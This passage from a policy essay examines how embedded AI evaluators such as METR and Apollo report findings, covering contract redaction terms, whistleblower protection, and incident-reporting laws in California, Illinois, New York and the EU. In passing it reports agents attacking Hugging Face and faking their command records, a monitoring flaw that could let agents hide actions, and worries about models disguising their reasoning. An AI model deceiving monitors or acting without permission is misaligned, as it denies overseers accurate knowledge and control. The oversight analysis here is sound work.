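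Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report such dangers internally. They must update the person who made a report every month and share reports with directors and officers at least once a quarter, except those accused of wrongdoing in the report. This gives a worried engineer a way to reach the board that managers can't legally block. However, a quarter is a long time in AI development; OpenAI's agents went from their message board to Hugging Face in about two months.

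SB 53 does not protect a covered employee who reports a danger to an embedded evaluator. If Korbak had told METR about a catastrophic danger, the law would not have protected him, although it might have if he had given the same warning to his manager. An employee who knows this may sensibly avoid telling the outsider best able to understand the problem.

The other gap is that the statute covers only employees of the developer who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Earlier drafts also covered contractors and unpaid advisers, but the final text does not. The six evaluators work for Apollo, so SB 53 almost certainly doesn't protect them from OpenAI. If one of them reported a danger to the attorney general and OpenAI responded by cancelling the project, they would have to rely on their contract. This is a strong reason to put GovAI's safe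 harbour in every agreement, and to extend it to cover loss of access as well as lawsuits.

A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would cover independent contractors as well as employees. This might include some embedded evaluators, depending on whether the developer contracts with them or with their employer. California could fix its own statute more directly by protecting embedded evaluators by name and allowing staff to report to them. Allowing staff to report to them would probably do more good, because there are only a few dozen embedded evaluators but thousands of employees who might have something to tell them.

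## How far a report can stay confidential and still be checked

An evaluator usually can't show readers all the evidence for its conclusions. It might conclude that a developer's monitoring software missed a whole class of agents, and the developer might then remove the transcripts that prove this before the report is published. Readers then have to decide how far to trust the conclusion without seeing that evidence.

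How well outside readers can check a redacted report depends on what the developer removed. If it removed only the evidence, readers have to rely on the evaluator's judgement, which may be good enough if the evaluator has a strong record. If it removed the finding, they have nothing to assess. If it also hid the fact that it had removed something, they will mistake the edited report for a complete one.

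Hiding the fact that something was removed is the hardest of these to justify, because a note that a paragraph is missing usually reveals little about its contents. Hiding removals also hurts honest developers. Suppose developers remove something damaging from 20 of 100 reports. Readers have to doubt all 100 unless evaluators mark the removals, which would let readers doubt those 20 and have more confidence in the other 80.

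### What the contracts allow

Evaluators started with very few rights to publish. METR did its first work on GPT-4 and Claude entirely under non-disclosure agreements, and said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that nobody should describe that work as an audit. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI still had the final say in 2025 over which of the evaluators' findings went into its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. Evaluators needed approval to publish only if they had tested a model before its release.

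The table compares more recent terms.

| Arrangement | Can the developer stop publication? | What can it remove? | Can the evaluator say that something is missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first tier (SecureBio) | Yes, by refusing approval | In effect, anything | Not publicly known |
| Anthropic's second tier | No | Limited redactions | Yes, and it can dispute them |
| Anthropic's third tier (METR) | No | Narrow categories, such as customer data | Yes, and it can dispute them |
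| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Apparently not | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion | Yes, and it can explain the effect on its conclusions |
| METR and Redwood Research's monitoring pilot at OpenAI | Everything except a broad summary | Sensitive information | No |
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report* | No, but a company could leave and take its information with it | Any non-public information about itself | Yes, but METR did so only for removals it thought highly relevant |

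Anthropic has moved furthest in giving up control over what an outside reviewer publishes. In March 2026 it could veto publication of METR's review of one of its risk reports. METR was free to say throughout that it was doing the review, so people would probably have noticed if nothing had appeared. Reuters reported that by October Anthropic could no longer veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can only require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what they cover.

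The value of these rights depends on how narrow the redaction categories are. CNA reports that redactions can cover "areas such as" customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture, so other areas may also qualify. Anthropic redacted an analysis of research bottlenecks from METR's November report, and that analysis doesn't obviously fit any of the three categories. METR began that work before the October agreement, so it isn't clear whether the new terms would have allowed the redaction.

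Legal privilege could also hide more than it seems to. Companies often have their lawyers commission the investigation of a serious incident, partly to keep the results out of court, but this doesn't always work. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report even if it hadn't expected a lawsuit. But an evaluator under contract can't ask a judge to decide whether a document is really privileged, so the contract could let an independent lawyer decide.

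Apollo Research's terms protect its conclusions better than its evidence. Apollo will publish one report on the incentives that training creates and another on tests, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect subversion. According to thezvi, both will list the questions Apollo couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions, so readers should at least be able to tell a well-supported claim from one they have to take on trust.

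Transluce, another of OpenAI's assessors, can't tell the public about results for models that OpenAI uses only internally. Outsiders most need an evaluator for these models, because nobody else can test them.

The monitoring pilot had the most restrictive terms of any completed assessment in the table. METR and Redwood Research gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published a broad summary on 22 October, more than ten weeks after they finished. Soni and Mehraj report that one of the flaws could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The details of such a flaw were worth keeping secret because an attacker could use them, as could a future model trained on text from the web. But that doesn't explain why the evaluators could not disclose that OpenAI had redacted something. They said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

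For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one about the industry. The companies decided which of their non-public information could be published, but had no right to approve the public text. They got a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. METR acknowledges that it left out some "interesting pieces of color" at the companies' request without showing where. It also dropped some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its overall assessment.

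A company could also leave the pilot at any time before approving its information, and METR would not disclose that it had left. This can make an industry look safer than it is. Suppose six developers join and two of them have a serious problem. If one of them leaves after seeing its private report, the public report covers five developers, one of which has the problem. Readers would think a fifth of the developers are affected, when the evaluator had found that a third are. There is no sign that any company left METR's pilot, but readers could not have known if one had.

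OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the report on the Hugging Face attack. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to its conclusions "except where explicitly noted". METR and Redwood Research published plenty that embarrassed OpenAI, so a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* went too far in writing that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense". But the commenter was right that a power to redact is more worrying when the developer can also decide whether to invite the evaluator back.

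### One finding under different terms

An invented example shows how much the terms matter. Suppose an evaluator finds that for six weeks a developer's monitoring software missed every agent that staff launched with one internal tool. Forty of these agents changed the training code for the next model without permission. An engineer tells the evaluator that managers knew about the gap for three weeks before anyone fixed it. Fully explaining the gap would reveal how the tool works, which the developer considers a trade secret.

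| Terms | What the public would probably learn |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's first tier | Nothing, or a version that Anthropic had approved |
| Anthropic's second and third tiers | The gap, the forty agents and the delay, with a note if Anthropic had removed details of the tool |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | That the software missed some agents, perhaps without the number, and how the missing evidence affects this conclusion |
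| The monitoring pilot | That the evaluators found gaps in monitoring and that OpenAI says it has fixed them |
| *Frontier Risk Report* | That agents at an unnamed company went unmonitored, or nothing if the company had left |

The delay is the part most likely to be left out, because it embarrasses managers and the evaluator learned of it from one person. Apollo could publish it only if OpenAI attested to it or Apollo confirmed it independently. At Anthropic, METR could look for messages sent at the time that showed who knew about the gap. But if the only clear record was a memo to the company's lawyers, METR could neither read nor publish it.

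The board's knowledge would depend more on the managers than on these terms. OpenAI received all 61 pages of the pilot report, and each company in the *Frontier Risk Report* received its own private report, so managers could have passed these reports to the directors in full. But in the example, the managers would be passing on evidence of their own delay. If they sent the directors only the public version, the board would know no more than the public. A contract could prevent this by requiring the evaluator to send the full report to the board's safety committee on the day it goes to managers.

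A regulator would be in a similar position. As far as is publicly known, none of these contracts requires the evaluator to tell a regulator anything, so an official would see only what the public saw and whatever the developer chose or was required to file. An agency with the power to demand documents could ask for the full report if it knew that one existed. It could learn that from the pilot's summary, but if a company had withdrawn from the *Frontier Risk Report* without public notice, the agency would not know what to ask for.

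### How METR judged Anthropic's redactions

Someone who has read the full text can tell the public whether the redactions are reasonable. METR has done this for two of Anthropic's reports on the risk that its models might sabotage its work or help cause a catastrophe in some other way. METR's reviews are *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the second of which concerns Claude Opus 4.6. METR applied the same four criteria in both.

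The first criterion is scope, meaning how much Anthropic removed and what kind of material it was. In 2025 the redactions were small and covered the status of some internal research and technical details of how Anthropic filters data, trains models and changes them between generations. METR confirmed that Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred, so readers knew which parts of the argument were complete. In 2026 Anthropic made five redactions, each with a footnote.

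METR then considered whether Anthropic's stated reasons were accurate. Anthropic labelled four of the five redactions in 2026 as protecting intellectual property. METR agreed about most of them but found that one contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic had labelled the fifth as a matter of public safety, and METR thought the label should also mention operational security. The distinction between intellectual property and commercial sensitivity matters because the second category is much looser, and a company could use it for almost anything that might put off a customer.

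The third criterion is balance, which compares the harm disclosure would do to Anthropic with its value to the public. METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would do Anthropic some harm and add little to readers' understanding of the risk, but that Anthropic could release some information from one of them with little harm to itself.

Finally, METR asked whether the redactions were material to its disagreements with Anthropic. In 2026 it said the redacted information had not much influenced its conclusions, but in 2025 some of it had mattered. Anthropic had redacted details of how Opus 4 differed from earlier and later models, including estimates of the growth in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. METR needed these to judge whether a newer model might be much more capable. It accepted that the numbers should stay secret,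 but persuaded Anthropic to tell readers that METR had received an estimate. Readers still had to trust METR's view of a number that METR could not directly verify.

Materiality is probably the most useful criterion for a reader judging a redaction. Readers can mostly ignore a missing passage if they know it did not affect the conclusion. The redactions in METR's November report on Anthropic's research were material, so its readers have to take more on trust.

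In these reviews, METR judged only the material Anthropic cut from the report, not information Anthropic had never included. In 2026 Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions privately, and METR did not assess whether each answer should have appeared in the public report. A developer can therefore avoid a visible redaction by leaving the information out of the original draft.

METR partly made up for this by publishing some of what it had learned. For example, Anthropic privately told METR that its automated scan for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power had failed on 4% of them. Anthropic had also checked those tasks by hand, which reassured METR. Anthropic also told METR that its tests of whether the model could secretly carry out a harmful side task had methodological problems and probably overstated the model's ability. METR became slightly less worried about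 that ability and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected faults.

The most valuable result of either review came in 2025, when METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not taught the model to make its written reasoning look innocent. Anthropic first indicated that any training pressure to do so had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Neither a reader of the public version nor an evaluator who only compared the redacted and unredacted texts could have found this mistake.

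METR also had to submit its own reviews to Anthropic. Anthropic changed nothing in 2025. In 2026 METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how training had changed between two models, and said none of its major conclusions depended on that point. Readers thus rely on METR to judge both Anthropic's redactions and Anthropic's effect on METR's text. A second organisation with access to both could check METR's judgement fairly quickly.

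Some evidence suggests that private access has not made METR lenient. In May 2026, after seeing non-public evidence from Anthropic, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated AI research in the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a staff survey that Anthropic relied on provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small.

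Readers can check some of METR's best criticisms for themselves. In the report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that none of 16 staff surveyed believed the model could soon be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. METR pointed out that five of them had at first said this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers only after Anthropic followed up. Anthropic had published the earlier answers in its system card, so any reader could confirm this. Each detail a developer publishes gives people other than its chosen evaluator a chance to find such errors.

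### How METR guards what it learns

Developers will show an evaluator more if they trust it not to leak. In February 2026 METR described how it handles their secrets. It assigns information to one of six levels, from public to internally siloed (hidden even from most METR staff). The level appears as a prefix on documents and Slack channels, so nobody has to remember it.

Information about unreleased models is among the most restricted. METR gives each model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and staff refer to its developer as the "playful-panda lab" even when everyone in the conversation knows which company it is. Only researchers evaluating the model can use it or see what it writes. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

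The policy also warns about leaks that are easy to overlook. A calendar entry on the display outside a meeting room can reveal a project, and so can a forecast on a public prediction market. An employee who says that METR doesn't have access to a certain model can also leak information, because people can work out the rest by elimination. This last example is a fair argument against labeling every redaction in full detail, since the label can sometimes reveal what was redacted, though a vaguer label would usually prevent this.

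These precautions have drawbacks for readers. METR tells its staff not to comment on developers on the basis of non-public information, so if a developer removes something from an official report, nobody at METR can supply it informally. Siloing also leaves fewer colleagues able to check the work. METR began its 2025 review with a small team and could share the information with the rest of its core staff only later. GovAI suggests having colleagues from outside the project review the findings, but this works only if the contract lets them read the evidence.

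### Monitors' reports in the courts

American courts have had to decide whether the public can read reports by corporate monitors. The leading case is *United States v. HSBC*. In 2012, after letting drug cartels launder money, HSBC accepted a monitor as part of a deal in which prosecutors would drop the charges after five years if the bank kept to its terms. Judge John Gleeson approved the deal but insisted on supervising it, and in 2015 he ordered the government to file one of the monitor's reports with the court.

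Hubert Moore, a customer in dispute with HSBC over his mortgage, then asked to see the monitor's report. The government and the bank objected, arguing that publication would show criminals where the bank's controls were weak and make employees less willing to talk to the monitor. Gleeson ordered the release of a redacted version in 2016, but the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, reversed his order the following year.

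The appeals court ruled on whether the public had a right to read the monitor's report, not on whether secrecy was good policy. Under its precedents, the public has a presumptive right to read a document only if it is relevant to a judge's work, and filing it is not enough. The court held that Gleeson had no power to supervise the agreement without some sign that prosecutors had behaved improperly. He therefore had no legitimate use for the report, so it was not a court record that the public was entitled to see.

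The decision has little bearing on a monitor whom a judge appoints to enforce an injunction, because the judge would need that monitor's report to decide whether the company had obeyed. It also leaves open other ways to get a report. But under this decision, if prosecutors settle with an AI developer in the same way, the monitor's findings could stay secret for the whole term of the agreement, even if the court holds a copy.

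In *100Reporters v. Department of Justice*, the nonprofit news organisation 100Reporters sought a corporate monitor's reports under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal agencies' records unless an exemption applies. The monitor was Theo Waigel, a former German finance minister. Siemens, the German engineering company, had accepted him when it pleaded guilty in 2008 to charges arising from worldwide bribery. The department refused to release the reports, and both Siemens and Waigel joined the case to oppose release.

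In 2017 the judge accepted that the exemptions for confidential business information and for an agency's internal deliberations could cover some of the records. But he found that the department had not justified withholding all of them, and he asked to see a sample. After reading it, he ruled in 2018 that the department could keep much of the material secret, but not all. His job was much like METR's when it reviewed Anthropic's redactions, except that he could order the release of a passage.

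A request like this would be harder to win today. In 2019 the Supreme Court made it easier for the government to withhold business information by ruling that a company need not show that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm. The Act also covers only records that a federal agency holds, so no one can use it to get a report that METR gives only to Anthropic.

### Why bank examinations stay secret

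Anthropic compared METR to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners publish far less than METR does. Their reports belong to their agency, and a bank that receives one generally may not show it to outsiders or reveal its own rating. An examiner who leaks a report can face criminal charges. The Freedom of Information Act has a separate exemption for bank examinations, and courts have usually interpreted that exemption broadly.

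This secrecy has limits. In lawsuits, a judicial doctrine called the bank examination privilege protects examiners' opinions and recommendations but generally not the facts in their reports, and a judge can override the privilege for good cause. Agencies publish most formal orders against banks. Much more can come out when a bank fails, as when the Federal Reserve published many of its confidential letters to Silicon Valley Bank within two months of the bank's collapse.

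BuzzFeed News requested a report by HSBC's monitor under the Act, and a lower court let the government withhold all of it under the same exemption, as a record of bank supervision. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington sent the case back for the lower court to consider whether releasing a redacted version would foreseeably harm the interests that the exemption protects. This is close to METR's balancing test, but applied to each part of a document instead of the whole.

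Secrecy in banking exists mainly to prevent bank runs. If depositors learn that examiners doubt a bank, they may withdraw their money and cause a bank that would otherwise have recovered to fail. AI developers have no depositors, and although news of gaps in a developer's monitoring might drive customers away, it would not usually make the developer's models more dangerous. A detailed account of an unfixed flaw could, which is a reason to delay publishing the details but not to suppress the finding.

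Banking secrecy is also easier to accept because examiners have other powers. An agency that finds a serious weakness can fine the bank or restrict its business without telling the public why. METR can't do either to Anthropic. It influences the company mainly through what it can tell the public, so a contract that takes away its right to publish leaves it with very little influence. A monitor with no power to compel a company should have stronger rights to publish than a bank examiner, but the OpenAI pilot gave METR and Redwood Research neither that power nor those rights.

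### Whether secrecy makes people more candid

Supporters of secrecy argue that people tell a monitor more if it won't repeat what they say. A manager who expects to see an admission in a newspaper will ask a lawyer before making it. In a 1992 case about bank examinations, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. reasoned that supervision depends on a continuing, informal exchange between examiners and the bank, and that publicity would damage this exchange.

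METR has acknowledged that demands for more disclosure might encourage developers to avoid discovering risks, according to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*. A company that had to publish every alarming test result might run fewer tests. To address this, METR suggests disclosing some information only to governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries.

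The argument for confidentiality is strongest when access is voluntary, because a developer that dislikes publicity can refuse access. The monitoring pilot gave two outsiders deep access to OpenAI's internal code, and perhaps OpenAI would not have agreed if it had expected all 61 pages to be published. METR let companies withdraw from the *Frontier Risk Report* without public notice, partly to protect its relationships with them, and four large developers took part.

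But candour matters less when the monitor can read the records itself. America's nuclear regulator publishes most of its inspectors' findings, apart from those on security, and plant managers still have to let the inspectors in. If staff at an AI developer became more guarded, an evaluator with access to logs and messages could still find most of what they left out. The need for candour is therefore a weaker reason for confidentiality at Anthropic, where METR has broad access, than at OpenAI, where Apollo depends more on what people tell it.

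Bank supervisors have also found that they can publish more than they once thought safe. In 2009, during the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve published stress test results for each of the 19 largest American banks, showing how much capital each might need in a deeper recession. This helped restore confidence, though many people had feared it would cause a panic. It helped partly because investors could see how the Fed had reached its estimates, and partly because the government had promised to provide capital if the banks couldn't raise it. AI developers have no such guarantee, so the comparison is imperfect, but the tests show that publishing a poor result need not lead to disaster.

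Secrecy can also protect the monitor from criticism. The public learned how politely the New York Fed's supervisors treated Goldman Sachs only because Carmen Segarra secretly recorded them. An evaluator that is too gentle in a confidential report may never have to defend it. If the evaluator publishes its reasoning, it can expect rivals and critics to look for mistakes.

The need for candour is mostly a reason to hide who said something. American air accident investigators are not allowed to release cockpit voice recordings, but they publish the relevant parts of the transcript and their conclusions about the cause. An evaluator could similarly report that managers had known about a gap for three weeks without quoting the engineer who said so. In a team of five, this might not protect the engineer. The evaluator would then need to find the same fact in a document or describe it more vaguely.

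Much of the remaining evidence could become public later. Google's Project Zero, which looks for security flaws in software, usually gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. OpenAI should likewise have less reason to withhold details of the flaws found in the monitoring pilot once someone has checked its patches. A contract could set a date for releasing the full report and require the developer to justify each passage it still wanted to withhold.

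An evaluator could make delayed release more credible by publishing a digital fingerprint of the full report on the day it finishes writing. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the text, and it would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single word. Readers could not learn the contents from the code, but when the report came out they could use it to check that nobody had changed the text. The method costs almost nothing and would discourage a developer from asking for quiet edits later.

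Some evidence would have to stay secret for years, such as a training method that gives a developer its lead over competitors or a technique that would help someone build a weapon. Publishing a fingerprint of that evidence or setting a deadline for releasing it would not help readers judge a conclusion that depended on it. At least one person whom neither the developer nor the evaluator had chosen would have to read the evidence and say whether it supported what the evaluator had published.

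## How findings reach regulators

A regulator could be that reader if the evidence reached it. As far as outsiders know, no embedded evaluator has a duty to report to a government, and it isn't clear that any has permission. The terms of Apollo Research's project at OpenAI, which thezvi quotes, cover publication, redactions and conversations with staff, but not reports to officials. OpenAI also has protocols for its assessors on resolving disputes and on responsible disclosure, and either could include a route to a regulator. Public accounts of Anthropic's agreement with METR concentrate on what METR may publish, so that agreement could also include such a route.

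An official could at least read in the public reports of Apollo Research which questions it couldn't answer, and put them to OpenAI.

GovAI wants to add a route to government later, which would open only after the developer's own governance had failed to deal with a particularly serious concern. Going to the developer first makes sense for most findings, because a developer can usually fix a fault faster than an agency can understand it, but it makes less sense when the board is part of the problem or time is short. GovAI also suggests contract terms that would help sooner. These could preserve evaluators' whistleblowing rights and set out what happens if a court or agency demands their files. Without terms covering such demands, a developer may withhold board minutes and incident reports, because others may be able to demand them once an outsider has them.

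Confidentiality clauses can cover almost everything an evaluator learns, so a contract can discourage reports to regulators without forbidding them. Since 2016, federal law has protected people who reveal a trade secret to an official in confidence, provided they do so only to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. This covers contractors as well as employees, so it probably covers embedded evaluators. But the developer could still end the project, and this protection doesn't cover reports of conduct that is dangerous but legal.

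| Law | What must be reported | To whom, and when | Does an outsider check? | What stays private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Critical safety incidents, and summaries of risk from internal use | The Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days for incidents and usually every three months for summaries | No | Both, since public records requests can't reach them |
| SB 813 (California) | Approved verifiers' methods and funding, but not their findings | A state agency and the Legislature, every year | Only if the developer volunteers | Trade secrets and security details |
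| AB 1405 (California) | Auditors' findings | The audited company, with no fixed deadline | The law regulates auditors but requires no audits | The whole report, unless the company releases it |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Critical safety incidents and annual audit reports | The emergency agency and the attorney general, within 72 hours for incidents and 30 days for audit reports | Yes, from 2028 | Whatever the developer redacts from the audit report |
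| RAISE Act (New York) | Critical safety incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | No | Trade secrets and security details in published documents |
| AI Act (European Union) | Serious incidents and reports on each model's risks | The Commission's AI Office, within 2 to 15 days for incidents under the code of practice | Usually, under the code, and the Commission can send its own experts | Trade secrets and source code |

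The state laws on developers apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties.

### California's incident reports

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists four kinds of critical safety incident: model tampering that causes serious harm, a catastrophic risk that materialises, a loss of control that does serious damage, and a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. Only evasion can count before anyone is harmed, and the statute defines it narrowly. The model must use deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

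The Hugging Face attack doesn't clearly meet this definition. Some agents faked the record of the commands they had run, which looks like deception, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill. But a lawyer could argue that the agents were trying to pass the test, not to deceive OpenAI, or that the episode did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. California's lawsuit counts the attack among 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports, but an incident can be a loss of control in the ordinary sense without being one that SB 53 requires anyone to report.

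A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. OpenAI had worked out its part in the attack by 20 July, so a report would have been due by 4 August, two weeks after the company told the public.

If METR tells Anthropic that an agent has deceived its monitoring system, Anthropic has discovered the incident and the period for reporting it begins, even if METR can tell nobody else. If Anthropic then failed to report it, METR would have grounds to suspect a violation of the law, and the federal protection for revealing trade secrets to officials would probably apply. METR could send the information to the Office of Emergency Services, because SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents. The office can choose whether to review these reports, though it must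 review those from developers.

The developer's report can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use, according to the requirements as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack. The developer does not have to attach transcripts or anything an evaluator wrote. An official might struggle to tell a minor incident from a serious one from such a report.

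The summaries of risk from internal use are more relevant to embedded evaluators, who spend most of their time on that subject. But the developer writes both the assessment and the summary. If an evaluator criticised an unpublished assessment, as METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report, the developer would have no clear duty to tell the Office about the criticism.

The attorney general or the Office may share incident reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The reports are exempt from disclosure under the state's Public Records Act. From 2027 the Office must publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated incident data. This report may not reveal much, because the law covers so few developers that a detailed description of an incident could identify the developer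 involved.

Neither California nor New York yet has a clear mechanism for verifying that a developer follows its own safety framework, according to the law firm Akerman. Secrecy matters more when the state has no clear way to check what developers file. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation of SB 53, but only after learning that the violation occurred.

### Approved verifiers and registered auditors

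California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September, three days before Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators. Both laws deal with the people who check AI systems, but neither requires a developer to hire them.

SB 813 creates a class of "independent verification organizations". By January 2028, a state agency must publish criteria for designating them, covering their expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a company may pay its verifier at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending a verifier for reasons such as misrepresentations in its audit reports.

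Each verifier must report to the agency and the Legislature every year, starting at least 12 months after its designation. The report covers the verifier's standards and methods, changes to its governance or funding that bear on its independence, and changes to the information in its application. The report does not have to include anything the verifier found at a developer, so officials could read it without learning that a model had failed a test for deception.

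The law's rule on redactions is better than the terms of several evaluators' contracts. A verifier that redacts these documents must describe, as far as security allows, what kind of material it removed and why, and must keep the original for five years.

Senator McNerney's office, which sponsored SB 813, calls the framework voluntary. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that meets the state's standards is relevant but not conclusive evidence. That might give a careful developer a reason to seek an audit, but a developer with something to hide would be better off without one.

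AB 1405 is stricter about who may do the work. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The term means an audit of internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. This might include some embedded evaluations, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. An evaluator who checks whether Anthropic follows its own could be auditing compliance with state law, so METR may have to register even if it doesn't call its work an audit.

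The chaptered text of *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) bars auditors that have a financial, business or other relationship reasonably expected to impair their independence, not counting the audit fee. Auditors also can't assess systems they helped build, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit as an employee of the company in the previous 12 months. Accenture would probably struggle to meet the independence requirement at Anthropic while it sells Claude.

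The Legislature weakened the rule on future employment. Earlier versions would have barred an auditor from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final version only forbids individuals to seek or accept such a job while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could start negotiating for one as soon as that work ends. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's own independence standards instead.

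Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the company it audited. The report must describe any deficiencies, with suggested remedies where appropriate, and any material gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received. The bill doesn't require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state. The auditor must keep the report and supporting documents for at least ten years, which could help an attorney general who already suspects a problem.

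The law also protects an auditor's employees, but only when they report misconduct by the auditor. It covers an employee who tells the attorney general that her firm ignored a conflict of interest, but an employee who reports that the developer's model is dangerous has to rely on other laws.

### Audits in Illinois

Illinois is the only state that requires outside audits of AI developers. Its law, SB 315, otherwise closely follows the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor must check each year whether the developer complies with the law, and assess the internal controls it uses to do so.

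McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed SB 315, explains that the bill requires developers to give auditors reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted ones, subject to reasonable security protocols. Developers and auditors could disagree about what is "reasonably necessary", but a developer can't provide only the published versions of its documents. The auditor can't have any financial interest in the developer apart from its fee, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result.

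The audit report must state whether the developer substantially complied with its duties or materially deviated from them. It also covers the quality of the developer's internal controls, how the auditor worked, and any conflicts of interest. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the lead auditor must also sign the report. The signature puts a named person's reputation at stake, which few other arrangements for checking AI developers do.

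The developer receives the auditor's report and has 30 days to publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, according to Latham & Watkins. It must also send a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and to the attorney general. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The officials who enforce the law may therefore never see some of the material that the auditor can read.

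Akerman compares Illinois's SB 315 to securities law, which makes companies disclose information and leaves the public to judge it. But investors can read a company's audited accounts unredacted, while a developer under SB 315 makes its own redactions, which the law requires only to be "appropriate." A developer might reasonably hide how an internal tool works from the public, but it has a much weaker case for hiding this from the attorney general.

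The attorney general could probably demand the full text in an investigation. The developer has to keep the text for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, so it should still exist. A summary of the law by the software distributor Carahsoft lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which only the attorney general can seek. These sums are small for companies with revenues in the tens of billions of dollars, though the publicity might hurt them more.

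Illinois could close most of this gap by making developers send the attorney general the unredacted report in confidence. Officials could limit the risk of theft by reading the reports at the developer's offices.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Officials will learn of incidents sooner than under California's longer deadline, but the first report may contain little that the developer has had time to check. New York doesn't require an annual outside audit. The department has long experience examining the banks and insurers it supervises, which may be an advantage if the new office borrows its staff or methods.

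### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission has stronger powers than any of these states. Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from a company that provides a general-purpose AI model in the EU. If the documents don't establish whether the company complies, or if the Commission wants to investigate a serious risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts to do this, and can request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code.

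The European Commission can fine a company that refuses to answer its questions, or gives misleading answers, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules only since August 2026, so it is too early to tell how readily it will use that power.

The Act's code of practice sets out how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused. As GovAI notes, signatories must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". They are exempt if the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exception could become important because the field is small.

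The code gives outside findings a regular route to a regulator, although it does not require anyone to work inside the company and these evaluations can still be remote tests through an interface. The developer must send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks and include any available reports from its outside evaluators, as far as their confidentiality obligations allow. A restrictive contract could therefore keep part of an evaluator's work out of the report, but the Commission would still know that the evaluation had happened and could demand the rest from the developer.

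The code gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Hugging Face attack would fit more easily into the code's category for cybersecurity breaches than into any of California's categories.

Article 78 requires officials, and the experts they appoint, to protect trade secrets and source code. They may request only strictly necessary data and must delete it when they no longer need it. The public may learn very little, as with bank examinations, but the Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market.

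The Act's main weakness is that it mostly covers models on the EU market, so it can miss models that developers never release. Its preamble suggests that a model used only for a company's internal processes is not on the market if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack might have fallen outside the Act on this ground, though OpenAI would have had to argue that an attack on another company didn't affect anyone's rights.

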